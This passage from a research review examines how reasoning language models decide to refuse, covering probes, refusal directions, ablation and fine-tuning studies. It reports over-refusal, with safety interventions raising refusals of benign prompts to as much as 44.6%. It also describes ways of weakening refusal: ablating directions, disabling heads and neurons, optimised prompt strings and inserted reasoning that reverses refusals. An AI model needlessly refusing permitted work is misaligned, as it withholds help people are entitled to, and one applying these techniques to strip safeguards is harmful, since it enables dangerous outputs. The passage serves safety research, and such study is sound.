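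They did measure replies in a separate experiment on individual neurons in the MLP layers. Switching off the neurons most associated with refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.26 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.19 points. It also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. Refusal in these models thus depends partly on neurons that also support reasoning, so editing them could change the reasoning text as well as the decision to refuse.

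Yan and colleagues found a related result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The model's harmful-answer rate rose by 8.70 points, and the average refusal score at the empty span fell from 0.336 to 0.188. The heads shifted their attention to the span almost as often as before, so the signal there had apparently weakened. Learning to reason seems to matter more than exposure to the texts. Across eight models, training on the original problems raised the harmful-answer rate by an average of 5.27 points, while training on the same stories with questions that only required copying a phrase changed it by −0.05.

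### Reasoning that moves into the answer

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models often reason even with reasoning off, which makes the two modes harder to compare. The span reserved for reasoning was empty, and the reasoning appeared in the answer. On competition problems from AIME24, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with reasoning off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode, wrote 1,729. Across the whole set, words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 184 times in Qwen3-8B's answers and never in the older model's. A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with reasoning off, depending on the model and the test. The models may partly have been following instructions, since the prompt in one of the paper's examples asks for step-by-step reasoning.

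In October 2026, Lei and colleagues showed that the amount of leaked reasoning depends on the type of question. Across six models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, a separate judge model found explicit inference before the final answer in 99.69% of responses to open-ended questions, 45.57% to multiple-choice questions and 5.15% to yes/no questions. Because these questions differed in subject and difficulty, the researchers also rewrote one set of numerical questions in each format and tested Qwen3-32B on them. The share of responses with explicit inference was 90.14% in open-ended form, 86.95% in multiple-choice form and 36.90% in yes/no form. The requested answer format therefore affects how much the model reasons, even when the problem stays the same.

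All of these tests used mathematics, science or general knowledge, not harmful requests. Leakage probably matters least for requests that the model refuses at once with a stock apology, because that leaves little room for reasoning before the refusal. It could matter more for borderline requests, where a model might begin its answer by weighing up the request before declining. An edit confined to the prompt would miss that part of the decision even with reasoning off.

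A follow-up study, *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), attributes leakage to both modes using the same MLP weights. The researchers gave each mode its own MLPs and kept everything else shared, including attention. They compared this design with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model retrained on the same examples. On AIME24 with reasoning off, the separate MLPs reduced the number of words such as "wait" from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, and average length from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens.

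The comparison model partly explains the size of that reduction. The released hybrid version of Qwen3-4B used only 0.17 such words per answer, although its answers were much longer, at 12,506 tokens. Still, both retrained models learned from the same examples, so separating the MLPs probably helped. Zong and colleagues linked most of the refusals they restored to the MLP weights. Released hybrid models still share their MLPs between modes, so an edit to those weights affects both.

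### Models that stop reasoning on their own

DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model with further training on reasoning, sometimes closes its reasoning span immediately after opening it. Rager, Wendler and colleagues noticed this in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) while mapping the topics that the model refuses, which include crime and subjects politically sensitive in China. The result looks like the empty span that researchers insert to switch reasoning off, but the model produces it without being told to.

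They examined 300 replies, balanced between refusals and answers. The model stopped at once in 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60% of the replies in which it stopped at once were refusals (a precision of 0.60). If the set contained 150 replies of each kind, the model stopped at once in 144 refusals and about 96 answers. Among the answers, immediate stopping was particularly common in short answers to harmless questions and in longer ones that matched official Chinese positions.

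Rager and colleagues then tested whether stopping the reasoning causes refusal. They took 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered and forced the reasoning to end immediately. The model refused three of them, including a question about types of tea, so an empty reasoning span usually isn't enough to cause refusal. More likely, the model stops reasoning when it already has a reply available, whether that is a refusal, a short fact or a memorised official position. For these prompts, the reply would then be determined before the reasoning starts. However, forcing the same stop on sensitive questions, which the model is already likely to refuse, might have a larger effect.

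The researchers also looked for a shift too small to change the reply. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Just after the end of the reasoning span, they subtracted the logit for "Okay" from the logit for "Sorry" and compared the results:

S = (Sorry − Okay, reasoning stopped at once) / (Sorry − Okay, full reasoning)

They report a ratio of 3.43 ± 1.21 and conclude that stopping makes refusal more likely. That follows only if "Sorry" already had the higher logit after full reasoning. If "Okay" was ahead, the same ratio would mean that stopping had moved the model further from refusal, for example by changing the logit difference from −1 to −3.43. The count of three refusals in 100 is easier to interpret, and it suggests that any shift towards refusal on harmless questions is small.

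In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) report that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 have one direction associated with refusal and another that suppresses reasoning. Giving such a model an empty reasoning span may therefore do more than remove the reasoning text, because in the model's own outputs an empty span nearly always accompanies refusal. A refusal direction measured in that context could include part of whatever makes the model stop reasoning, and that part would be of little use once the model reasons normally.

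### When the answer format changes the refusal signal

Answer format can affect refusal signals even when the reasoning mode stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions from a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions both in their original multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended attempts.

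Epifantsev and colleagues computed a refusal direction from other prompts and measured how closely the activations for each question aligned with it. For open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. In Qwen3-8B the difference was much weaker and noisier, and they treat it only as suggestive.

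Cosine similarity divides the component along r by the length of the whole activation:

cos(x, r) = (r̂ · x) / |x|

It can therefore fall because the refusal component shrinks or because the rest of the activation grows. A multiple-choice prompt adds a lot of other information, so the threefold drop may overstate how much the refusal signal itself weakened.

Other evidence suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, blocking the attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65. It also raised the probability of the token that usually begins a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while blocking random heads in the same layers had little effect. Because the rise was small, these heads explain only part of the missing refusal. When the researchers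 varied the parts of the prompt separately, the instruction about the answer's format was decisive, lowering the probability of a refusal whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message.

Switching reasoning off is also a change of format, because it tells the model that its next token must begin the reply. Whether such a change affects a refusal direction depends on how it acts on the activations. Let b stand for what all prompts share, f for the effect of the format and h for the usual effect of harmful content, and let i be any further effect that appears only when this format and harmful content occur together. The average activations are then:

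harmful prompts: b + f + h + i
harmless prompts: b + f

Subtracting them gives r = h + i. The general effect of the format cancels out, so the empty span in every prompt isn't by itself a reason to distrust a direction fitted with reasoning off. But the subtraction keeps i. If i is large with reasoning off and small or different with reasoning on, the edit will act partly on something that is no longer there.

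The Llama result suggests that i can be large. In open-ended form, the questions that the model usually refused scored 0.08 to 0.09 higher than benign prompts in cosine similarity. In multiple-choice form the gap was less than 0.01, so the format removed about nine tenths of it. None of these studies made a comparable measurement for switching reasoning on or off. The closest evidence is from Yan and colleagues, whose probes separated refused from answered requests in the empty span but not in the averaged reasoning text.

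An edit fitted with reasoning off might therefore be fitted partly to the format. A researcher can check for this before turning reasoning back on, for example by fitting the edit with the official off setting and testing it with another method of suppressing reasoning or a different instruction about the form of the answer. If the edit loses much of its effect in that test, a similar loss with reasoning on would be weak evidence that the model had reconsidered the request. If the edit works in all the formats without reasoning and fails only when the model reasons, the reasoning text is a much more likely cause.

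## From mid-2025: whether the written reasoning decides refusal

Comparing the two modes of a hybrid model can show that refusal changes when the model reasons, but not whether the words of the reasoning cause the change. The model's processing of the prompt might already determine whether it refuses, with the reasoning then written to match. Yamaguchi and colleagues left reasoning on and compared the models' behavior after different chains of thought for the same prompt. They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models that learned to reason from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (below, the distilled Llama model) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (the distilled Qwen model).

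### A narrower claim about more models

The first version of the paper appeared in July 2025 under another title and concentrated on the distilled Llama model. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that refusal in this model is determined during its reasoning, not at the boundary between prompt and response. They found a direction in its activations that separated cautious replies from incautious ones. Changing the activations along this "caution" direction only while the model wrote its reasoning was enough to control the answer.

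The researchers also tried to influence the caution signal through the prompt. They used a program to search for strings of characters that would weaken refusal when added to a harmful request. Without such a string, the model gave harmful responses about 17% of the time. Strings optimised only for the first words of the model's output raised this to 31%, and strings also optimised to reduce the caution signal early in the reasoning raised it to 57%. The signal therefore seems to affect the answer, though the strings may have had other effects. The strings were much less effective on related models, adding 13 percentage points in the distilled Qwen model and 3 in a version with 14 billion parameters.

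The researchers acknowledged that they had studied mainly one model, sorted each prompt by a single reply and checked side effects only informally. The later version, retitled *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which Yamaguchi and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, covers four models, samples up to 25 answers per prompt and measures losses in general ability. It also makes a weaker claim, that models do not decide whether to refuse solely before they begin to reason, which allows for the prompt to have a large influence too.

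### Same prompt, different reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model's refusal depends on the prompt alone or also on which chain of thought the model writes. They collected 1,946 prompts from five public test sets, some clearly harmful and others borderline. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of them that the researchers added another 500 borderline prompts for this test, making 2,446. For each prompt, every model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers following each one, giving up to 25 answers.

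A judge model scored each answer without seeing the reasoning:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal rating is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore gets an overall score of 0, and a detailed and convincing harmful answer scores close to 1. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the four models tested. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores had roughly the same distribution as those of GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge for this measure.

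For each prompt, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores in two ways. First, they calculated it across all the answers to the prompt. Second, they calculated it separately for the answers that followed each reasoning text and averaged the results. They then averaged each figure across prompts.

Suppose a prompt leads to two reasoning texts, and every answer after one scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The standard deviation among the answers after each text is 0. Across all the answers, the mean is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.5. The text therefore accounts for all of the variation. If half the answers after each text had scored 0 and half had scored 1, both standard deviations would be 0.5 and the text would account for none of it.

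| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled Qwen | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning reduced the standard deviation by about half in the two distilled models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning, it almost always makes the same choice between refusing and answering.

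Some of this reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no influence, because a group of five scores tends to vary less than a group of 25. Suppose 24 answers to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1. The pooled standard deviation is 0.196. The five answers that share a reasoning text with the stray answer, including the stray itself, have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the other four groups have 0, so the average is 0.08. That is a drop of 59%, even though a single stray answer is almost no evidence about the reasoning. The averages for the two distilled models and Qwen3-8B are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this effect to explain.

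Individual prompts provide better evidence. For some, the pooled standard deviation was near 0.5 but the standard deviation within each reasoning text was near 0, so some texts consistently led to refusal and others to compliance. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all five answers would agree within each of five texts only about once in a million times. Yet in each model the researchers examined further, at least 32 prompts met their criteria for this pattern, which allowed only slight disagreement. For these prompts, the reasoning text clearly affects whether the model refuses.

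The test is of little use for requests that a model refuses every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model might make its decision during the reasoning and still reach the same conclusion in every text. Both standard deviations would then be low, as they would be if the prompt had determined the decision. Plainly harmful requests, the main target of safety interventions, often fall into this group.

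Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, supplied part of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning and tested whether the model refused. When the supplied text argued that a harmful request was acceptable, the model answered six of ten requests that it had consistently refused, and five of the same ten in a repeat. When the text argued that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. These samples are very small, and even seven refusals out of seven are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 65%. Activations along the refusal direction also moved towards compliance, but about one in five random directions showed as much movement, so only the changed answers count as evidence.

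The experiment shows that reasoning text written by a researcher can reverse a firm refusal. It doesn't show that the model would ever write such reasoning itself. GPT-OSS-20B might also process inserted reasoning differently from its own. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger GPT-OSS-120B has a direction for how well the reasoning matches the prompt, and this direction might respond to text the model would not have written.

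### Where the text settles the outcome

A complete reasoning text may determine the answer simply because it ends with a decision. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-20B ends its reasoning by writing that it must refuse. The answer then only has to follow that decision, which the model could have reached much earlier.

To find out when the outcome becomes settled, the researchers split reasoning texts into sentences. They had the model write new reasoning and a new answer ten times from the prompt alone, then ten times with the first sentence of an earlier text in place, then with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The text up to a given sentence has probably settled the outcome if the ten answers agree, and hasn't if they still vary.

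Yamaguchi and colleagues report results for the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B on 32 prompts each. In the distilled Llama model, variation in the outcome fell sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after just one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually over the course of the reasoning.

The researchers drew these prompts at random from those with varied outcomes, requiring a pooled standard deviation of at least 0.43 and an average within-text standard deviation of at most 0.03. This selection guarantees that the outcome is uncertain before the reasoning starts and nearly certain once it ends, so only how it becomes more certain in between is a finding. The experiment can't show how often reasoning determines refusal across all requests, because the selection left out every prompt that a model always refused or always answered.

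The two models were also given different prompts, because each was tested on requests whose outcomes varied for that model. The published examples for the distilled Llama model include requests for fake news that would cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are more borderline. One asks for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, and two of the five reasoning texts led to an answer while three led to refusal. The gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B could come from its training in reasoning about safety policies, but borderline requests may also take longer for any model to assess. A fair comparison would need prompts whose outcomes vary in both models.

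### The effect of the opening sentence

The early drop in the distilled Llama model led Yamaguchi and colleagues to test opening sentences separately. They took openings the model had written for six harmful requests and had it continue reasoning from each one and answer, 15 times per opening. Openings with nearly the same meaning could produce opposite outcomes. For one request, the average compliance score ranged from 0.00 after one opening to 0.98 after another.

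The effect wasn't always so decisive. The paper lists 28 openings for the six requests. After 16 of them, the average score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.9, so the model nearly always refused or nearly always complied. After the other 12, the average ranged from 0.11 to 0.87, which means the rest of the reasoning or the answer could still change the result.

The same openings had similar effects in the distilled Qwen model. For 23 of the 28, both models' average scores were on the same side of 0.5. For the other five, the distilled Qwen model's score was above 0.5 and the distilled Llama model's was below it. The two models started from different base models but trained on text from the same teacher, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both may have learned the teacher's associations between particular openings and refusal.

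On some prompts, the first words of the distilled models' reasoning thus seem to affect refusal much as the first words of a reply did in Qi and colleagues' chat models. If so, a model's reasoning can cause it to refuse without long deliberation. One sentence can be enough, and its wording may depend partly on chance.

An edit confined to the prompt could therefore survive reasoning by changing how likely the model is to open cautiously. A brief change at the start would probably have less influence in GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome took longer to settle on the selected prompts.

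### Removing a refusal direction with reasoning on

Yamaguchi and colleagues then applied the 2024 method of directional ablation to all four models. They used 75% of the 1,946 prompts to find directions and tested on the rest. Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, but Yamaguchi and colleagues compared refused prompts with answered ones from the same collection of harmful and borderline prompts. The resulting direction should therefore reflect refusal more than harmfulness, although the refused prompts may still have been more harmful on average.

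They computed two directions for each model. The prompt-end direction came from the template tokens after the user's message, using prompts that the model either refused or answered in at least 80% of its replies. The reasoning-wide direction came from the average activation over the whole reasoning text, using only texts after which all five answers refused or all five complied. They then removed each direction at every token of the prompt, reasoning and answer, and had the models respond again with reasoning on.

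The table gives refusal rates on 487 test prompts. A prompt counts as refused if the average compliance score of the answers to it was below 0.4.

| Model | Before ablation | Prompt-end direction removed | Reasoning-wide direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Distilled Qwen | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

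Both directions weakened refusal in every model, but averaging the answers makes ablation look more complete than it was. If a model refused a prompt half the time and complied fully the other half, its average score would be 0.5, and the prompt would not count as refused.

The effect was uneven in a smaller test on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused. After ablation, the models' average compliance scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.82 with the prompt-end direction and from 0.50 to 0.89 with the reasoning-wide direction. Scores also varied widely within each model. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in these models than in chat models that answer immediately. That comparison relies on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, which used different prompts and measures of refusal, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

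Ablation also reduced performance on harmless tasks. The researchers tested each model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by a relative 5 to 30%. A 20% relative loss would take a model from solving 50% of the problems to solving 40%. Arditi and colleagues had found much smaller changes in chat models, but their tests were easier and probably required much less reasoning.

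This loss makes the effect on refusal harder to interpret. If a model needs to reason to recognise a problem with a request, an edit that damages its reasoning could reduce refusals without acting on a separate refusal mechanism. The same difficulty applies to the neurons that Yan and colleagues switched off in Qwen3. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the loss only for the reasoning-wide direction, so the prompt-end direction might do a different amount of damage.

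### Prompt-end and reasoning-wide directions

The two directions usually had low cosine similarity, even at the same layer. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this to mean that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. Some of the difference could instead arise because the directions come from different tokens. The prompt-end direction reflects what a model computes before it writes anything, while the reasoning-wide direction draws on hundreds of words that the model may have written after the outcome was settled. Reasoning that leads to refusal might discuss laws and risks, for example, and the reasoning-wide direction could partly represent those subjects.

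Only the distilled Llama model responded very differently to the removal of each direction. On the 24 prompts that every model normally refused, its average compliance score was 0.89 without the reasoning-wide direction and 0.29 without the prompt-end direction. The other three models scored 0.04 to 0.11 higher without the prompt-end direction than without the reasoning-wide one. On the 487 test prompts, all four models refused less often without the reasoning-wide direction than without the prompt-end one, but the difference was at most 3.5 points outside the distilled Llama model. The two tests together don't clearly show which removal has the larger effect in those three models.

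The researchers removed both directions at every token, so the comparison doesn't show where either one acted. The result for the distilled Llama model therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that its outcomes were often settled in the first sentence. Yang and colleagues later tried to separate these effects in the same model.

In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the prompt-end direction often broke the reasoning. On the 24 prompts, 39.9% of the reasoning texts never finished, up from 2.4% before the edit, and some looped or became gibberish. The researchers scored these failures as 0. Since the overall average was 0.56, the responses that did finish must have averaged about 0.94. The edit thus nearly eliminated refusal when the model finished its response.

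Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing while keeping its output coherent. Removing a prompt-end direction changed only 4% of refusals on new prompts. Removing the average direction from the reasoning eliminated 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. Both studies found that ablation could damage this model's output, but their results differ sharply on how much the prompt-end direction affects refusal. The reason is unclear, because the studies used different prompts and may have applied the ablation differently.

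*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* compares three directions in the activations of GPT-OSS-120B. The refusal direction separated the activations most cleanly, but its causal effect was brittle. A harmfulness direction produced smoother changes, though strong steering along it reduced the model's abilities. The direction that best predicts refusal may therefore not be the best one for controlling it.

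Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted all their edits with reasoning on. Even their prompt-end directions came from prompts formatted for reasoning, which they selected by how the model answered after reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, removing the prompt-end direction lowered refusal by 51.5 points with reasoning on, but there is no corresponding figure with reasoning off, so we can't calculate persistence. Because Qwen3-8B can run in both modes, a researcher could fit the direction at the empty reasoning span, measure how much removing it lowers refusal with reasoning off, and then repeat the measurement on the same requests with reasoning on.

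## From late 2025: refusal signals before the reasoning and at its end

For some prompts, the reasoning text changes whether a model refuses, but resampling that text doesn't show what happens inside the model as it reasons. Two studies tracked refusal signals token by token and reached different conclusions. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that in some models the signal stays strong through the reasoning and drops just before the answer. Ri and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the outcome is largely predictable before the reasoning begins.

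### A drop just before the answer

Yin and colleagues studied ten reasoning models, including the distilled Llama and Qwen models that Yamaguchi and colleagues had tested. Their probe is a logistic regression, which converts an activation h into a probability of refusal:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to examples. For each one, they gave the model a prompt, its reasoning and the template tokens that close the reasoning, then recorded the last layer's activation at the final token. The trained probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

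In models that answered many harmful requests, the score rose gradually, levelled off and then fell abruptly at the closing template tokens. The plateau was about as high as in safer models from the same families. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on safety tests, the score fell little or not at all, and in such models it sometimes rose at the end. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models detect harmful requests and produce an internal signal to refuse them, but that something suppresses this signal at the closing tokens.

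When the researchers shortened the reasoning by closing it early and forcing an answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. This agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with reasoning on.

### The heads behind the drop

The closing tokens are the same in every response, yet the drop appeared on harmful prompts and not on benign ones. Attention must therefore bring in whatever causes it from earlier in the text. To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues used the fact that the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have written to it. Without σ, the probe is linear, so its score is a sum too, and each head's part can be calculated separately. If Δh is what one head adds to the stream at the closing tokens, its score is

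s = w · Δh + b

The constant b is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Most heads scored close to neutral. A small number in the deeper layers pushed strongly against refusal, and Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads. The score captures only a head's direct contribution and leaves out how the head can change what later layers write.

The researchers then multiplied the output of the selected heads by a factor γ, where 1 leaves a head unchanged and 0 removes its contribution. Setting γ to 0 for 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The unedited distilled Llama model gave harmful answers to 32.0% of requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the distilled Qwen model to 31.2%. Switching off 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that setting because removing so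 many heads can make the output collapse.

It isn't entirely clear what the 3% refers to. The abstract describes it as 3% of the suppression heads, but the experiment uses 1%, 3% and 10% as cutoffs for deciding which heads count as suppression heads. That suggests the 3% is a share of all heads, which would be about 31 of the 1,024 in the distilled Llama model. If it were a share of a much smaller group, it might be only one or two heads.

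This is causal evidence that the heads affect refusal, but it does not show that they do so only at the end. Yin and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the closing tokens, but the scaling formula applies along the whole sequence, so the edit could also have changed how the model processed the prompt or what it wrote in its reasoning. They did not report how often the edited models refused harmless requests. They note that a head may serve several tasks and that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing head.

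### Training on the largest drops

Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data. If a model already recognises harm, they reasoned, a few well-chosen examples should be enough to restore refusal. They took about 40,000 safety-training examples from the WildJailbreak collection and calculated for each

misalignment score = plateau score − final score

They then fine-tuned the distilled Llama and Qwen models on the 700 highest-scoring examples and compared the results with those from training on larger selections. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, with the Llama model first in each pair.

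| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 |
| All | about 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 |
| Chosen by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 |
| Chosen by the size of the drop | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 |

The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7% in one place and 1.3% in another. Only the 1.7% figure agrees with 700 examples out of 40,000. The paper also claims harmful-answer rates below 5%, although three of the four results in the bottom row are 5% or 6%.

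Training on the 700 examples clearly removed most of the harmful answers, and accuracy on general knowledge and science questions changed by at most a percentage point. It is less certain that the size of the drop was a good way to choose the examples, because none of the comparisons used 700 randomly chosen ones. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples selected without a probe. Harmful answers on another benchmark fell from 37.3% to 0.3% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 0.2% in the Qwen model. However, refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 41.6% in the Qwen model. A small dataset can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers even if its examples aren't chosen by the size of the drop, and part of the reduction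 may come from general caution.

### What the probe detects

The probe's training data make the plateau hard to interpret. All the refused examples were responses to harmful requests from AdvBench, and all the answered ones came from ordinary, harmless chat, so a probe could classify them by detecting harm rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Yin and colleagues report that their probe also worked on JailbreakBench, but not whether it could distinguish harmful requests that a model refused from those it answered.

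The drop suggests that the probe detects more than harm. A request is just as harmful at the end of the reasoning as in the middle, so a pure harm detector's score should have stayed high. At the closing tokens, where the researchers trained it, the probe probably reflects the coming reply. The tokens in the middle of the reasoning are unlike any in its training data, and a high score there may mean only that the text concerns something harmful. If so, the model detected the harm throughout but may never have been about to refuse, in which case the suppression heads promote an answer rather than override a refusal.

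Other experiments support this interpretation. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning on, Yan and colleagues' harmfulness probe kept working, but their refusal probe gave overlapping scores for refused and answered requests. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), which describes the internal states of medical models in words, found signs of concern about unsafe clinical requests whether the model later refused or complied. Refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was processing the request, but in all 14 by the time it answered. It appeared in none of the six cases where the model complied. The sample is small, but it shows the same separation between recognizing danger and refusing to help.

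A more direct test would compare plateaus within a single model, between harmful requests it refuses and harmful requests it answers. If the plateaus are equally high, the plateau reflects harm. If they are clearly higher for refused requests, it also contains information about refusal.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues measured how well a probe separates refusals from answers within harmful prompts, within benign prompts, and across both. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful set had 2,500 prompts, most of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The benign set for this test had 6,750 prompts that look harmful but aren't. Each model responded once to every prompt, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one.

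The probe, again a logistic regression, used the final layer's activation at the first token of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen answer. Suppose three refusals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The refusal scores higher in five of the six possible refusal-answer pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

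The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. With harmful and benign prompts pooled, the four models reached 0.90 to 0.97. The highest pooled value exceeds 0.95, so the first range evidently comes from scoring the two sets separately. Recognising that a prompt is harmful therefore can't explain those scores. A second probe, given only the first word the model had written, did little better than chance, with pooled values of 0.50 to 0.60.

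AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so measuring how often the probe is right requires choosing a cutoff. For this, Ri and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of refusals and the share of answers that the probe classifies correctly. Qwen3-8B answered 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so a probe that always predicted an answer would score well on ordinary accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy. The probes reached 76% to 88%, though the abstract gives only the upper figure.

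The researchers trained further probes at 20 positions in the prompt to find out where the signal arises. Predictions were weak over most of the request and improved sharply near its end in all four models. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a probe partway through a request has no access to the rest of it. Even so, most of the information was present before the model had written anything.

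### How much the later reasoning changes

Ri and colleagues next asked whether the reasoning alters the outcome after this point. For each prompt, a model wrote eight reasoning texts. The researchers cut every text at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses after each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the variation is

V = 4q(1 − q)

V is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin tosses would give an average V of 0.875. After 20% of the reasoning, average V was below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further with longer excerpts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is mostly settled early on.

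The measure doesn't quite establish that the outcome stays the same. The researchers say they sampled final responses directly from the shortened text, so a model that always refused when stopped at 20% and always answered after its full reasoning would have a V of 0 at both points. Testing whether the outcome changes requires comparing q across the cuts. In a separate test of reasoning length, three of the four models tended to become more compliant as they reasoned longer, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Forcing the models to reason beyond their usual length changed little.

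A low average can also hide the prompts where reasoning matters most. V would average 0.2 if about one response in 19 differed from the others for every excerpt, or if a fifth of the excerpts led to an even split and the rest to unanimous responses. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts with varied outcomes, so their results are compatible with the low average here.

Ri and colleagues also compared reasoning on with reasoning off, using 32 responses per prompt in each mode. The majority decision changed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found almost no change in overall refusal rates, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate. It also found that, with reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's refusals without an explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9% and ethical justifications became more common.

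Finally, the researchers looked for signs of deliberation. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards an answer or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning texts switched between the refusal side and the answer side at least once. For every switch, the researchers sampled 100 final responses after the last sentence on the old side and another 100 after the last sentence on the new one. In 71% to 92% of cases the refusal rate did not change significantly, and about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome. With 100 responses on each side, a small effect could easily go undetected. But among the switches with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome towards the new side, so a minority of these passages seem to influence the decision.

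### Existing interventions and over-refusal

If models rarely use their reasoning to reconsider a request, prompting or training them to write about safety might only make them more cautious. Ri and colleagues tested nine published interventions on the four models. Three work while the model is running, such as SafePath, which starts the reasoning with a short reminder about safety. The other six involve further training. The table shows some of the results, with refusal rates on benign prompts taken from a core set of 2,885.

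| Model and intervention | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own safe reasoning (ThinkSafe) | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, none | 70.6% | 21.2% |
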